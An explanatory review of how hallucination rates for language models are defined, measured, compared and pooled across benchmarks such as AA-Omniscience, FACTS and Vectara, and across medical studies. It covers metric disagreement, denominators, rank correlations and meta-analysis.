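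They call the resulting changes *prompt multiplicity*. They measure it across a benchmark by *ambiguity*, the share of questions on which at least two prompts produce different answers. For a single question they use *self-consistency*, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer, and they treat 0.8 or more as consistent. If a model picks one option under 18 of the 20 orders and another under the remaining two, its self-consistency is about 0.81, so the answer is consistent. If the split is 17 to 3, it is about 0.73 and the answer counts as "randomness".

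The label "randomness" includes answers that a normal benchmark would mark as correct. Ganesh and colleagues reason that if a right answer depends on the order of the options, the user runs the same risk of getting a wrong one. Their other two labels are for consistent right answers and consistent wrong answers. They deliberately avoid the word "confabulation".

Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost equal accuracy on Med-HALT, at 34.8 and 34.6 percent, but the first changed its answer on 61 percent of the questions and the second on 31 percent. A more consistent model is not necessarily safer. On a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, every time. The base version of the model also chose tetracycline under the default prompt but switched answers when the options moved.

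Ganesh and colleagues publish the accuracy and ambiguity of all 16 models but do not calculate how much the ranking changes. Ranking the models on Med-HALT by highest accuracy and by lowest ambiguity gives two almost unrelated orders, with a Spearman rank correlation of about −0.08 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation). Llama 2 13B ranks second for accuracy but twelfth for low ambiguity, and Pythia 6.9B ranks tenth for accuracy but second for low ambiguity. Ten of the models are within about one percentage point of each other in accuracy, so their accuracy ranking is partly noise.

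Ganesh and colleagues tested four detection scores on three benchmarks, which gives 12 combinations. The average score differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of them, but between right and wrong answers in only six. They conclude that the detectors pick up consistency and not correctness. Because six of the 12 combinations did separate right from wrong answers, it would be more accurate to say that the detectors pick up consistency more than correctness. The direction of the result agrees with what Kim and colleagues found.

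The models are older, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and people seldom give models multiple-choice options in ordinary use. Changing the 0.8 threshold to 0.7 or 0.9 moves some answers between randomness and the consistent labels, although the pattern for the detectors holds.

### Different measures on the same answers

Most researchers label outputs with an automatic measure rather than by hand, and the choice of measure can change the count as much as the choice of definition. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six types of measure across four datasets, 37 models and five methods of generating text. For two of the datasets they used existing labelled responses, so each measure scored the same text.

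One of these tests used 10,000 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones from ChatGPT. About half the sampled answers were hallucinations.

| Measure | What it does | Answers flagged | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval consistency | a trained model scores factual agreement | 619 | 49% |
| GPT-4 | a language model follows written instructions | 3,712 | 66% |
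| Critic | a classifier trained on dialogue looks for unfaithful text | 4,076 | 54% |
| Q² | a program turns the answer into questions and checks them against the source | 4,680 | 87% |
| Ensemble | a statistical method combines the other five | 4,991 | 87% |
| K-BertScore | a program compares the meaning of the answer and the source | 5,125 | 76% |

The "hallucination rate" of the same 10,000 answers therefore ranges from 6 to 51 percent. K-BertScore misjudged about a quarter of the answers, yet the number it flagged was close to the true number because its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. The figures for Q², K-BertScore, UniEval and the ensemble also make these methods look somewhat better than they are, because Kulkarni and colleagues chose the cut-off for each that best matched the labels.

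No measure was reliable on every dataset. UniEval flagged 6 percent of the HaluEval answers but 2,949 of 2,950 responses in a set of conversations. Critic scored 0.83 for agreement with the labels on one collection of dialogues but only 0.49 on another, where random labelling would score between 0.50 and 0.56. The measure called GPT-4, which used the smaller GPT-4o mini, had the best average score, 0.74. The measures mostly correlated weakly with one another, and UniEval and GPT-4 correlated negatively on some of the dialogue data.

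Some of this disagreement comes from definitions and some from measurement error, and the study cannot fully separate the two. A measure that flags almost every response is failing under any definition. The GPT-4 judge, by contrast, followed a written rule, which for the dialogue data counted a response as a hallucination if it agreed with the source but went beyond it. Under that rule, the true remark about a dry cough in the clinic summary would be a hallucination, though a judge of factuality would accept it.

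The choice of measure changed how models compared. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. These refusals scored low on K-BertScore because they do not resemble the source, but high on Critic and GPT-4 because they contain no false claims. Whether larger models appeared to hallucinate less also depended on the measure. On TruthfulQA, scores from GPT-4 improved with model size, but scores from K-BertScore did not. Kulkarni and colleagues give no overall rank correlation between models, so it is unclear how much a full ranking would change.

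*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a similar experiment on detectors. Testing a detector requires deciding which answers are wrong, and many researchers do this with ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. When a language model judged the answers instead, the detectors' measured performance often fell sharply. On a set of questions from Google searches answered by Mistral, the AUROC of a simple detector based on the probability the model assigned to its own text dropped by 45.9 percent, and that of another detector, Eigenscore, dropped by 30.4 percent. For Mistral, the detectors' scores under the two methods correlated only weakly, so a detector that did well under ROUGE did not reliably do well under the judge.

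### Grouping errors by severity

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a medical audit published in September 2026, Allaf and Ozcan put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models and coded the 500 responses. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a bracket system or treatment protocol that does not exist. They then labelled the errors by what a clinician who believed them might do. A fabricated protocol or a wrong force value could change treatment, a fabricated device would mostly waste time, and an untraceable citation would make the advice harder to check.

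Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8 percent) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0 percent) contained an error in the clinical group. The first figure uses the audit's lenient rule, which counts any citation that the program did not verify, even if the database request failed. The strict rule counts a citation only if the search finished and found nothing, which lowers the total to 371 responses (74.2 percent). The table gives the percentage of each model's 100 responses.

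| Model | Any hallucination, lenient rule | Any hallucination, strict rule | Clinical group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 50 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 64 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 78 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 79 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 16 |

Allaf and Ozcan's figures barely support their conclusion that overall prevalence and clinical errors rank the models differently. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 change places, and they are one point apart under the lenient rule. Under the strict rule, the order is the same as for clinical errors. The distance between the models does change, shrinking from 27 points for overall prevalence to 6 for clinical errors. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two models differed significantly in clinical errors. This does not prove that they are equally safe, because 100 questions gave only a 56 percent chance of detecting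 a 6-point difference.

The audit also directly compares "unsupported" with "false". An automatic rule flagged 53 responses for numerical claims without a verified source. When the two authors checked them, they found that nine contained a wrong number and 36 contained acceptable numbers that lacked a source. They could not decide on the other eight. Counting unsupported numbers instead of wrong ones would have inflated this category almost sixfold.

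The 13 percent figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined "clinical", and no outside clinician rated the responses. The researchers chose the severity groups after the main analysis but before calculating results by group. If only fabricated protocols count, the rate is 11.4 percent. Adding fabricated devices to the reported definition raises the rate from 13 to 24.8 percent, and the differences between models become clearly significant. This broader definition is reasonable because a clinician who tries to use a device that does not exist may fail to choose a suitable one. The broadest definition, which excludes only errors that consist purely of bad citations, gives 43.6 percent.

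The coding rules counted a fabricated protocol as a clinical error only if the question itself contained something invented, and 60 of the 65 clinical errors came from such questions. The clinical error rate therefore describes how these models respond to false premises, not how often they would mislead an orthodontist in ordinary use. The rules also excluded a fabricated protocol if the response expressed any doubt. Dropping that exclusion raised the rate only from 13.0 to 14.4 percent, but the overall difference between the models was no longer statistically significant (the p-value rose from 0.040 to 0.406).

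## Comparing and averaging hallucination benchmarks

Most people who choose an AI model see a benchmark score under a heading such as "hallucination rate" or "factuality", but not the outputs behind it. They may compare that score with one from another benchmark or average several. But evaluators on different benchmarks check answers against different references, count different things as one item and divide by different totals. On one test, a current model gets about 12 percent of the questions wrong but has a hallucination rate of about 57 percent, and both figures are correct.

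### What current benchmarks score

Some benchmarks test what a model can recall without documents or web search. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of short factual questions, and a grading program marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a harder test of the same kind. Its original 6,000 questions cover law, health, business, software and other subjects (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Another language model gives each answer one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke (24.8 million Btu per short ton). "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted.

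Other benchmarks test faithfulness to a document. Vectara, which sells document software, has models summarise more than 7,700 articles using only the information in each. A detection program scores every summary from 0 to 1, and the whole summary is labelled a hallucination if it scores below 0.5. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that labels of this kind tend to count true statements as hallucinations when they are not in the source document.

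Google DeepMind's FACTS suite has four parts, and a model's overall FACTS Score is the plain average of its accuracy on them (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). In FACTS Parametric, models answer short questions from memory. In FACTS Search, they have a web search tool. In FACTS Grounding, they write long answers based on a supplied document, and in FACTS Multimodal, they answer questions about images.

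Accuracy in the image test depends on omissions as well as false statements. A response must include the essential facts on a list that people wrote for that image, and it must not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's name was in white on the mural, when it is in black underneath. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 46.9 percent, although only 58.8 percent of its responses were free of contradictions. GPT-5 mini had a higher share of responses without contradictions, 65.1 percent, but it covered fewer of the essential facts and came fifth in accuracy.

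A model that declines to answer is treated in three different ways:

| Score | What evaluators compare the output with | Unit | Effect of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | a known answer | question | lowers the rate |
| Vectara hallucination rate | the article | whole summary | none, because the item drops out |
| FACTS Parametric accuracy | a known answer | question | lowers the accuracy |

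Vectara publishes an "answer rate" beside its hallucination rate so that readers can see whether a model avoided the difficult articles.

Different models lead different benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led FACTS Search and FACTS Parametric in March 2026, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5.2 as the leader on Grounding and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader on Multimodal. When Vectara introduced its current set of articles in late 2025, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked first, with a hallucination rate of 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest FACTS average at about the same time, had a rate of 13.6 percent and missed Vectara's top 25.

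### Three denominators for the same answers

AA-Omniscience reports three figures. Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partially correct ones, *i* for incorrect ones and *a* for questions the model did not attempt. Then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so the denominator excludes correct answers.

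At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of all questions correctly, answered 12 percent wrongly, and declined or partly answered the other 9 percent. Its net score is 67, which is its accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers.

| Denominator | Calculation | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Questions attempted | 12 / (79 + 12) | about 13% |
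| Questions not answered correctly | 12 / (100 − 79) | about 57% |

Artificial Analysis uses the term "hallucination rate" only for the last of these. Because the calculation starts from whole numbers, the true share of wrong answers could be from 11 to 13 percent and the hallucination rate from 51 to 63 percent. The middle row also assumes no partially correct answers. If the remaining 9 percent were all partially correct, the model would have attempted every question and that row's figure would be 12 percent. Partial answers don't affect the last row, because its denominator already includes them.

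A rate of this kind is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from spring 2026, defines the measure correctly and reports a hallucination rate of 85.53 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This means that when the model did not have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. That is a real weakness, but a reader who saw only the number could easily conclude that 86 percent of the model's answers were false. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57 percent, the highest of any model at the time, and a net score of 20, so it answered about 37 percent of the questions wrongly.

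The article gives hallucination rates and net scores for two competitors as well, which is enough to work out how often each was right and wrong. The last two columns below show what happens to the score if a wrong answer costs one point or five. (The hallucination rate for GPT-5.5 comes from a slightly lower reasoning setting than its other figures.)

| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score, penalty of 1 | Net score, penalty of 5 |
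|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 | −128 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 | −56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 | −53 |

Of the three models, GPT-5.5 ranks first if wrong answers carry no penalty, Gemini if they lose one point and Claude if they lose five. Jackson and colleagues chose a penalty of one, so each wrong answer cancels one right answer. This may be more suitable for a trivia game than for a pharmacy, where a wrong answer can harm someone. But with a penalty of five, a model that declined every question would score zero and beat all three. Even with a penalty of one, it would have placed fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

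A model can have a low hallucination rate and still answer few questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate in the original test, 26 percent, but its accuracy was only 16 percent. It therefore answered about 22 percent of all questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly. On the current page, LFM3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. By the formula, it declined or only partly answered 92 percent of the questions it did not get right, but its accuracy cannot be worked out from the rate alone.

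Conversely, a model that knows a lot can have a higher hallucination rate even though it gives fewer wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch announcement for the benchmark, reports a hallucination rate of 48 percent for Claude 4.1 Opus, which looks better than the 57 percent for Fable 5.2. But Claude 4.1 Opus answered about 31 percent of all questions wrongly, compared with about 12 percent for Fable 5.2. The two took different versions of the test, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and it warns that most models score lower as a result. Fable 5.2, the newer model, therefore made fewer errors on what was probably a harder set of questions.

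FACTS Parametric lets readers compare the denominators on one set of questions. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6 percent of them, answered 16.0 percent correctly and got about 16 percent wrong. It had the fewest wrong answers of the 15 models but the second-lowest accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 76.4 percent, but almost never declined and got about 22 percent wrong. Under the Artificial Analysis formula, GPT-5 mini would have a hallucination rate of about 20 percent and Gemini 3 Pro about 94 percent. Cheng and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 beats GPT-5 on accuracy, 57.0 to 55.7 percent, but that GPT-5 declined more often and was right on 64.3 percent of the questions it attempted, compared with 58.2 percent for o3.

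When models rarely decline to answer, it makes little difference whether wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions or only of those attempted. In the hallucination test of *SSP-Bench* (2026), a suite for safety, security and privacy, models declined 2.28 percent of the questions on average and never more than about 10 percent. Ranking them by the share of all questions without a wrong answer gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy on attempted questions, with a Kendall's tau of 0.934, where 1 means identical rankings. The choice of denominator therefore matters most for tests like AA-Omniscience, in which models are invited to abstain.

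### Wrong claims and responses with errors

Model rankings can also change with the unit counted. In 2025 OpenAI published error rates for four of its models on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing turned on, giving both the share of individual claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
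|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o when scored by claim, but slightly less accurate when scored by response. Length probably explains part of this difference. If 7.7 correct claims are 87.3 percent of the total, a typical o3 response contained about 8.8 claims, of which 1.1 were wrong. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 7.8 claims, of which 1.0 were wrong. A model that makes more claims per response has more chances to get one wrong, even if each claim is equally reliable.

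Length may not be the whole explanation, because the response figure counts only major errors. If more of o3's wrong claims were major, that alone could have changed the order. The gaps are also small (0.2 and 1.4 percentage points) and the chart has no margins of error, so calling the two models equal would be safer than ranking them.

The two GPT-5 models beat both older ones on either measure, but the size of the improvement depends on which measure is used. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5 main had a 26 percent lower share of wrong claims and 44 percent fewer responses with a major error, and a company could truthfully advertise either number.

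Vectara's rate also depends on length, since one unsupported statement is enough for a summary to count as hallucinated. Its rates are higher for longer articles. Longer articles may be harder to summarize, but the instructions also allow a summary of up to a fifth of the article's length, which leaves more room for errors.

### Whether the benchmarks agree with one another

If two tests measure the same thing, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it was missing. Some of the best models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked near last when questions on the same subject asked them to complete a passage.

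AA-Omniscience has public and private question sets with the same rules and grader, and across 86 models the net scores on the two sets correlate at 0.991. This is good evidence that the benchmark ranks models consistently, but it can't show that the net score measures hallucination as others define it.

Across the four parts of FACTS, agreement is much weaker. The published scores of 15 models give the following rank correlations:

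| | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounding** | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| **Multimodal** | | 0.54 | −0.10 |
| **Parametric** | | | 0.23 |

With only 15 models, two unrelated tests would have a correlation above about 0.5 or below about -0.5 one time in twenty, so only the two highest values are clearly different from zero. The models are also all strong commercial ones. Adding some weak models would probably raise the correlations, because weak models tend to do badly on everything.

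The largest study of agreement between benchmarks covers much more than factual errors. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They excluded eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable and calculated how similarly the other 48 ranked the models.

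Capability benchmarks generally agreed with others in their group, but safety benchmarks often did not. The average correlation within a group was 0.29 lower for safety concepts than for capability concepts, and many pairs of benchmarks for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. Two tests of "bias" could therefore rank the same models in unrelated or opposite orders.

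Desai and colleagues examined whether the method of scoring explained the pattern. They predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that a program matches to a fixed text, and free answers that a language model grades. A shared format had about twice the effect of a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped the formats into just two categories, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted higher agreement. One multiple-choice test of refusal, for example, ranked models more similarly to other multiple-choice tests than to free-answer tests of refusal. The result held when they looked only at newer models and when they replaced the default grading model.

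The study does not show that hallucination benchmarks disagree, because it included only one benchmark for truthfulness and none for faithfulness, which left no pair to compare. According to its appendix, TruthfulQA is the only one of the 56 benchmarks whose stated concept is truthfulness. Desai and colleagues classed it as a test of knowledge, which is a capability, so it is not one of the safety benchmarks that agreed so poorly. The study also includes two collections of summaries, but it scores them by the word pairs they share with a reference summary, which does not check whether they are faithful.

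The benchmarks in the group that contains TruthfulQA agreed closely with one another. A statistical model that gave each AI system a single level of ability predicted its answers on two knowledge benchmarks almost as accurately as one that gave it a separate level for each benchmark. This does not establish that the tests measure one concept, because knowledge benchmarks agreed about as closely with reasoning benchmarks as with one another. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor behind scores on another collection of benchmarks appeared to be a proxy for model size. Two benchmarks can therefore agree because large models do better on most tests.

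The finding about format may still matter here, because these benchmarks are scored in different ways. A detection program scores Vectara's summaries, language models grade AA-Omniscience and FACTS, and TruthfulQA is multiple choice in the version that Desai and colleagues used. If format affects rankings of factual accuracy as it affects rankings of safety, some of the disagreement between these benchmarks comes from format rather than from how they define hallucination. The earlier experiments, in which automatic measures disagreed about identical text, also suggest that definitions don't explain all of the disagreement.

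### Several dimensions or poor measurement

Desai and colleagues warn against reading low correlations as a sign of badly made tests. A safety concept may have several real dimensions, and a model can be strong on one and weak on another. The same argument applies fairly strongly to FACTS, because remembering a boxer's record and sticking to a legal document are different tasks, and there is no obvious reason a model that is good at one should be good at the other. Cheng and colleagues built the suite on the assumption that a model can have one of these abilities without the other.

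A comparison of similar tests gives this reply some support. *SSP-Bench* compared its newly generated questions with an existing group of factual question-answering tests, and the two ranked 77.9 percent of 190 pairs of models in the same order. FACTS Grounding and FACTS Parametric, which test different tasks, agreed on 62 of 105 pairs, or 59 percent, when chance would give about half. The two studies used different models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if memory and faithfulness were separate abilities and tests of memory measured memory fairly well.

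There is less evidence on tests of faithfulness. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both ranked in the top four on FACTS Grounding, but both had hallucination rates above 10 percent on Vectara's benchmark, well behind its leaders. Several of those leaders, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are not in the published FACTS results, so too few models appear in both sets of results to tell whether the two benchmarks conflict.

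Several dimensions of hallucination would explain why format predicts agreement so well only if models behave differently when they write freely than when they choose from a list. Desai and colleagues cannot rule this out. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed separating such explanations by measuring every concept with every method. For hallucination, researchers would score the same models on both memory and faithfulness, each by multiple choice, by a grading model and by human raters. If faithfulness scores agreed across all the methods but differed from memory scores, the dimensions would be real. If scores agreed mainly when the method was the same, the benchmarks would be measuring the method. None of these studies did this for hallucination.

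If the dimensions are real, "hallucination" is one name for several different things (the jingle fallacy), and "model A hallucinates less than model B" is incomplete unless the dimension is specified.

### When an average is meaningful

Averaging makes sense when several tests measure the same quantity, each with some error, because the errors partly cancel and the mean is more reliable than any single score. Two random halves of AA-Omniscience would meet this condition, but the four parts of FACTS do not appear to, since most of them correlate weakly with one another.

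An average can also be an index, which deliberately combines different things. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up ratings of five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, and the total can be useful even if the signs don't rise and fall together. Low correlations among the parts therefore don't rule out an index, but whoever builds it has to justify the choice of parts and weights.

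FACTS gives its four parts equal weight, but parts with more widely spread scores have more influence on the ranking, and the spread differs greatly between parts. Parametric scores run from 15.8 to 76.4 percent, while Search scores run only from 60.0 to 83.8 percent. As a result, the ranking of the 15 models by FACTS Score closely matches their ranking on Parametric (a rank correlation of 0.92) but only loosely matches their ranking on Search (0.37). Averaging each model's four ranks instead of its four percentages moves GPT-5 mini up from twelfth place to eighth and GPT-4.1 down from seventh to eleventh.

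Two models with similar averages can also be good at different things:

| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 |

A law firm that wants contract summaries should care more about Grounding, where Gemini 2.5 Flash leads by 34 points, than about the average, where o3 leads by 1.6. Weighting the scores by intended use would fix this mismatch. If nine out of ten requests concern a supplied document and the tenth needs an answer from memory, weighting Grounding and Parametric accordingly gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a score of 66 and o3 a score of 38. If those proportions are reversed, o3 leads by 55 to 35. Each weighted average is the share of requests the model would handle correctly if the requests resembled the benchmark.

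Hallucination benchmark scores usually do not show how often a model will be wrong in ordinary work, because benchmark designers choose difficult questions. FACTS Parametric contains only questions that five models all got wrong at an early stage of its construction, and FACTS Search leaves out questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. A weighted average of such scores does not estimate the ordinary error rate either, though it can help someone choose between models.

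An average has no clear meaning when its parts are fractions of different things. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81 percent on the original AA-Omniscience, as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, and one of more than 10 percent at Vectara, as a share of the summaries it wrote. The mean of the two is at least 45 percent, but it is not a percentage of either questions or summaries. As a share of all questions, the AA-Omniscience figure would be about 49 percent, which is how often the model was wrong. That figure would still measure memory, while Vectara's measures faithfulness, so anyone who averaged them would need to explain why a user should care about both equally.

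## Pooling error rates in reviews of medical studies

Meta-analysis is the standard method in medical research for averaging the results of separate studies, such as twenty trials of the same drug. It could also combine many separate AI "hallucination rates" into one figure, with a margin of error, for a hospital or regulator to quote. The method allows for differences in the studies' results, but it cannot detect whether the studies counted different things as hallucinations.

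### How a meta-analysis averages rates

Most reviewers use a *random-effects model*, which splits the rate that each study reports into three parts:

y = μ + u + e

Here y is the reported rate, μ is the average true rate across all comparable studies, u is the difference between this study's true rate and that average, and e is the sampling error from examining a limited number of responses. The variance of u is the *between-study variance*, written τ². The variance of e, written v, is about p(1 − p)/n for a rate p measured on n independent responses.

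The pooled rate is a weighted mean:

pooled rate = Σwy / Σw, where w = 1 / (v + τ²)

When the between-study variance τ² is zero, the largest studies dominate the pooled estimate because their sampling variance v is smallest. As τ² grows, the weights even out until every study counts about equally, however many responses it contains.

To estimate τ², reviewers measure how widely the k studies scatter around their mean ȳ, which they weight by 1/v:

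Q = Σ(y − ȳ)² / v

Sampling error alone would make Q about k − 1. The excess gives two common measures of disagreement, both of which reviewers set to zero if they come out negative:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / C, where C = Σ(1/v) − Σ(1/v²) / Σ(1/v)

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

The square root of τ² is the typical distance between a study's true rate and the average. I² is the share of the variation in observed rates that sampling error does not explain, and readers often mistake it for a measure of how much the true rates differ. Suppose two studies find rates of 36 and 40 percent. With 100 responses in each, I² is zero, because chance could easily produce the gap. With 10,000 in each, I² is 97 percent, although the gap is still four points.

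A random-effects model lets the true rate vary from study to study but assumes that every study measured the same kind of event. If one hospital reported the share of its patients with a fever and another reported the share with a fracture, the formulas would still produce a pooled rate, an interval and an I².

### Two studies that average 58 percent

*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the written records of 67 patients with gastrointestinal symptoms and asked each model for a diagnosis four times per case. Doctors compared each response with the record and counted a hallucination if the response contained any fabricated information, such as a symptom or test missing from the record. They found hallucinations in 685 of 1,876 responses, or 36.5 percent.

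*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on one image from each of 180 scans, asking for a diagnosis once with details about the patient and once without. Radiologists counted a hallucination if the response described a finding absent from the image, or misidentified the type of scan or the part of the body. They found hallucinations in 1,875 of 2,520 responses, or 74.4 percent.

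In *AI in conjunctivitis research*, Hasnain, Aurangzeb and colleagues (2025) used "hallucination rate" in yet another sense. They asked two models for 30 references about an eye infection and looked up each one.

| | Yang and colleagues | von der Stück and colleagues | Hasnain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared the output with | the patient's record | the image | PubMed and Google Scholar |
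| Counted | invented information | an invented finding, or the wrong scan type or body part | a fake, inaccurate or irrelevant reference |
| Unit | response | response | reference |
| Result | 36.5% | 74.4% | 13% and 7% |

The first two studies together recorded 2,560 hallucinations in 4,396 responses, or 58 percent. This combined rate is 22 percentage points above the rate for reading records and 16 below the rate for reading images, so it describes neither task. The combined rate also depends on how often the researchers repeated their questions. If Yang and colleagues had asked about each case once instead of four times and found the same rate, the combined rate would be 68 percent.

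A random-effects calculation on the same two results gives 55 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 18 to 93 and an I² of 99.9 percent. The wide interval shows that the studies disagree, but the calculation still treats the responses as independent, even though the 1,876 responses about gastrointestinal cases concern only 67 patients.

The difference in definitions probably does not explain the 38-point gap between these two studies. The radiologists' definition is broader because it includes mistaking the scan type or body part, but von der Stück and colleagues report the same total, 1,875, for invented findings alone, so a narrower definition would have given the same rate. (The matching totals are slightly odd, because the researchers also counted four refusals to answer as misidentified scans.) The task is a more likely explanation, since the models interpreted an image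 in one study and a written record in the other. The models also differed, and only GPT-4o appeared in both.

### What counts as a false reference

Researchers disagree about how to classify a citation that gets some details of a real paper wrong. This complicates pooling error rates for references, which should otherwise be easier to pool than those for diagnoses because a reader can look up whether a paper exists. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a neurocritical care study from August 2026, counts any inaccuracy in a citation as a hallucination. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* counts a citation as a hallucination only if the paper does not exist or at least two of the title, first author and year are wrong. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related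 Information* counts only papers that cannot be found and puts wrong details in a separate category.

| What the model cites | Conjunctivitis | Neurocritical care | Scabies | Rosacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paper that does not exist | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A real paper with the wrong first author and year | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A real paper with only the year wrong | yes | yes | no | no |
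| A real paper, cited correctly, on an irrelevant subject | yes | no | no | no |

The conjunctivitis column gives the rule as Hasnain and colleagues state it, but they seem to have used a narrower one when counting. They report two fake references out of 15 for ChatGPT and two out of 30 for DeepSeek. They also mention incomplete author lists and wrong issue and volume numbers among ChatGPT's references, but apparently left these errors out of the total. A reviewer who relied on the stated definition would misclassify the result. The difference between the models, 13 and 7 percent, is also too small to mean much with two fake references each.

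Counting inaccurate references as well as fabricated ones roughly doubles the error rate in the two studies that report enough detail to compare. The neurocritical care study found inaccuracies in 165 of 300 references, including 85 that cited papers that did not exist. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, from 2023, classified 47 percent of 115 references as fabricated and another 46 percent as real but inaccurate.

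| Rule | 2023, 115 references | 2026, 300 references |
|---|---|---|
| The paper does not exist | 47% | 28% |
| Any inaccuracy, including a paper that does not exist | 93% | 55% |

The 2026 rate is lower under either rule. But a reviewer who took the fabrication rate from 2023 and the hallucination rate from 2026 would see a rise from 47 to 55 percent and might conclude that newer models invent more references. The topics and prompts also differed, so even a comparison under the same rule does not show how much of the difference is due to newer models.

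### Reviews that pooled and reviews that did not

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, also from 2023, pooled the references from six earlier studies and reports that 51 percent of the 732 were fabricated. Rates in the individual studies ranged from 17 percent of 178 medical references to 94 percent of 18 geography references. A single radiology study supplied nearly half of the 732 references, so it had the most influence on the combined rate.

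A random-effects calculation using only the published percentages gives a pooled rate of 58 percent (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), with a confidence interval from 34 to 82 percent and an I² of 98 percent. The estimated standard deviation of true rates between studies (τ) is about 29 percentage points. A *prediction interval*, which estimates where the true rate of a new study would fall, would run from 0 to 100 percent, so the average is almost no help in predicting the next study's result.

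Meta-analyses from 2026 pool other outcomes of medical language models. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* combined 39 studies and found that the models answered 63.7 percent of questions correctly, with a confidence interval from 60.3 to 67.1 percent and a prediction interval from 29.7 to 91.7 percent. I² was 91.5 percent. Accuracy differed significantly between models, but grouping the studies by model did not remove the variation between their results. The studies of ChatGPT-4 had a pooled accuracy of 73.0 percent and an I² of 87.2 percent.

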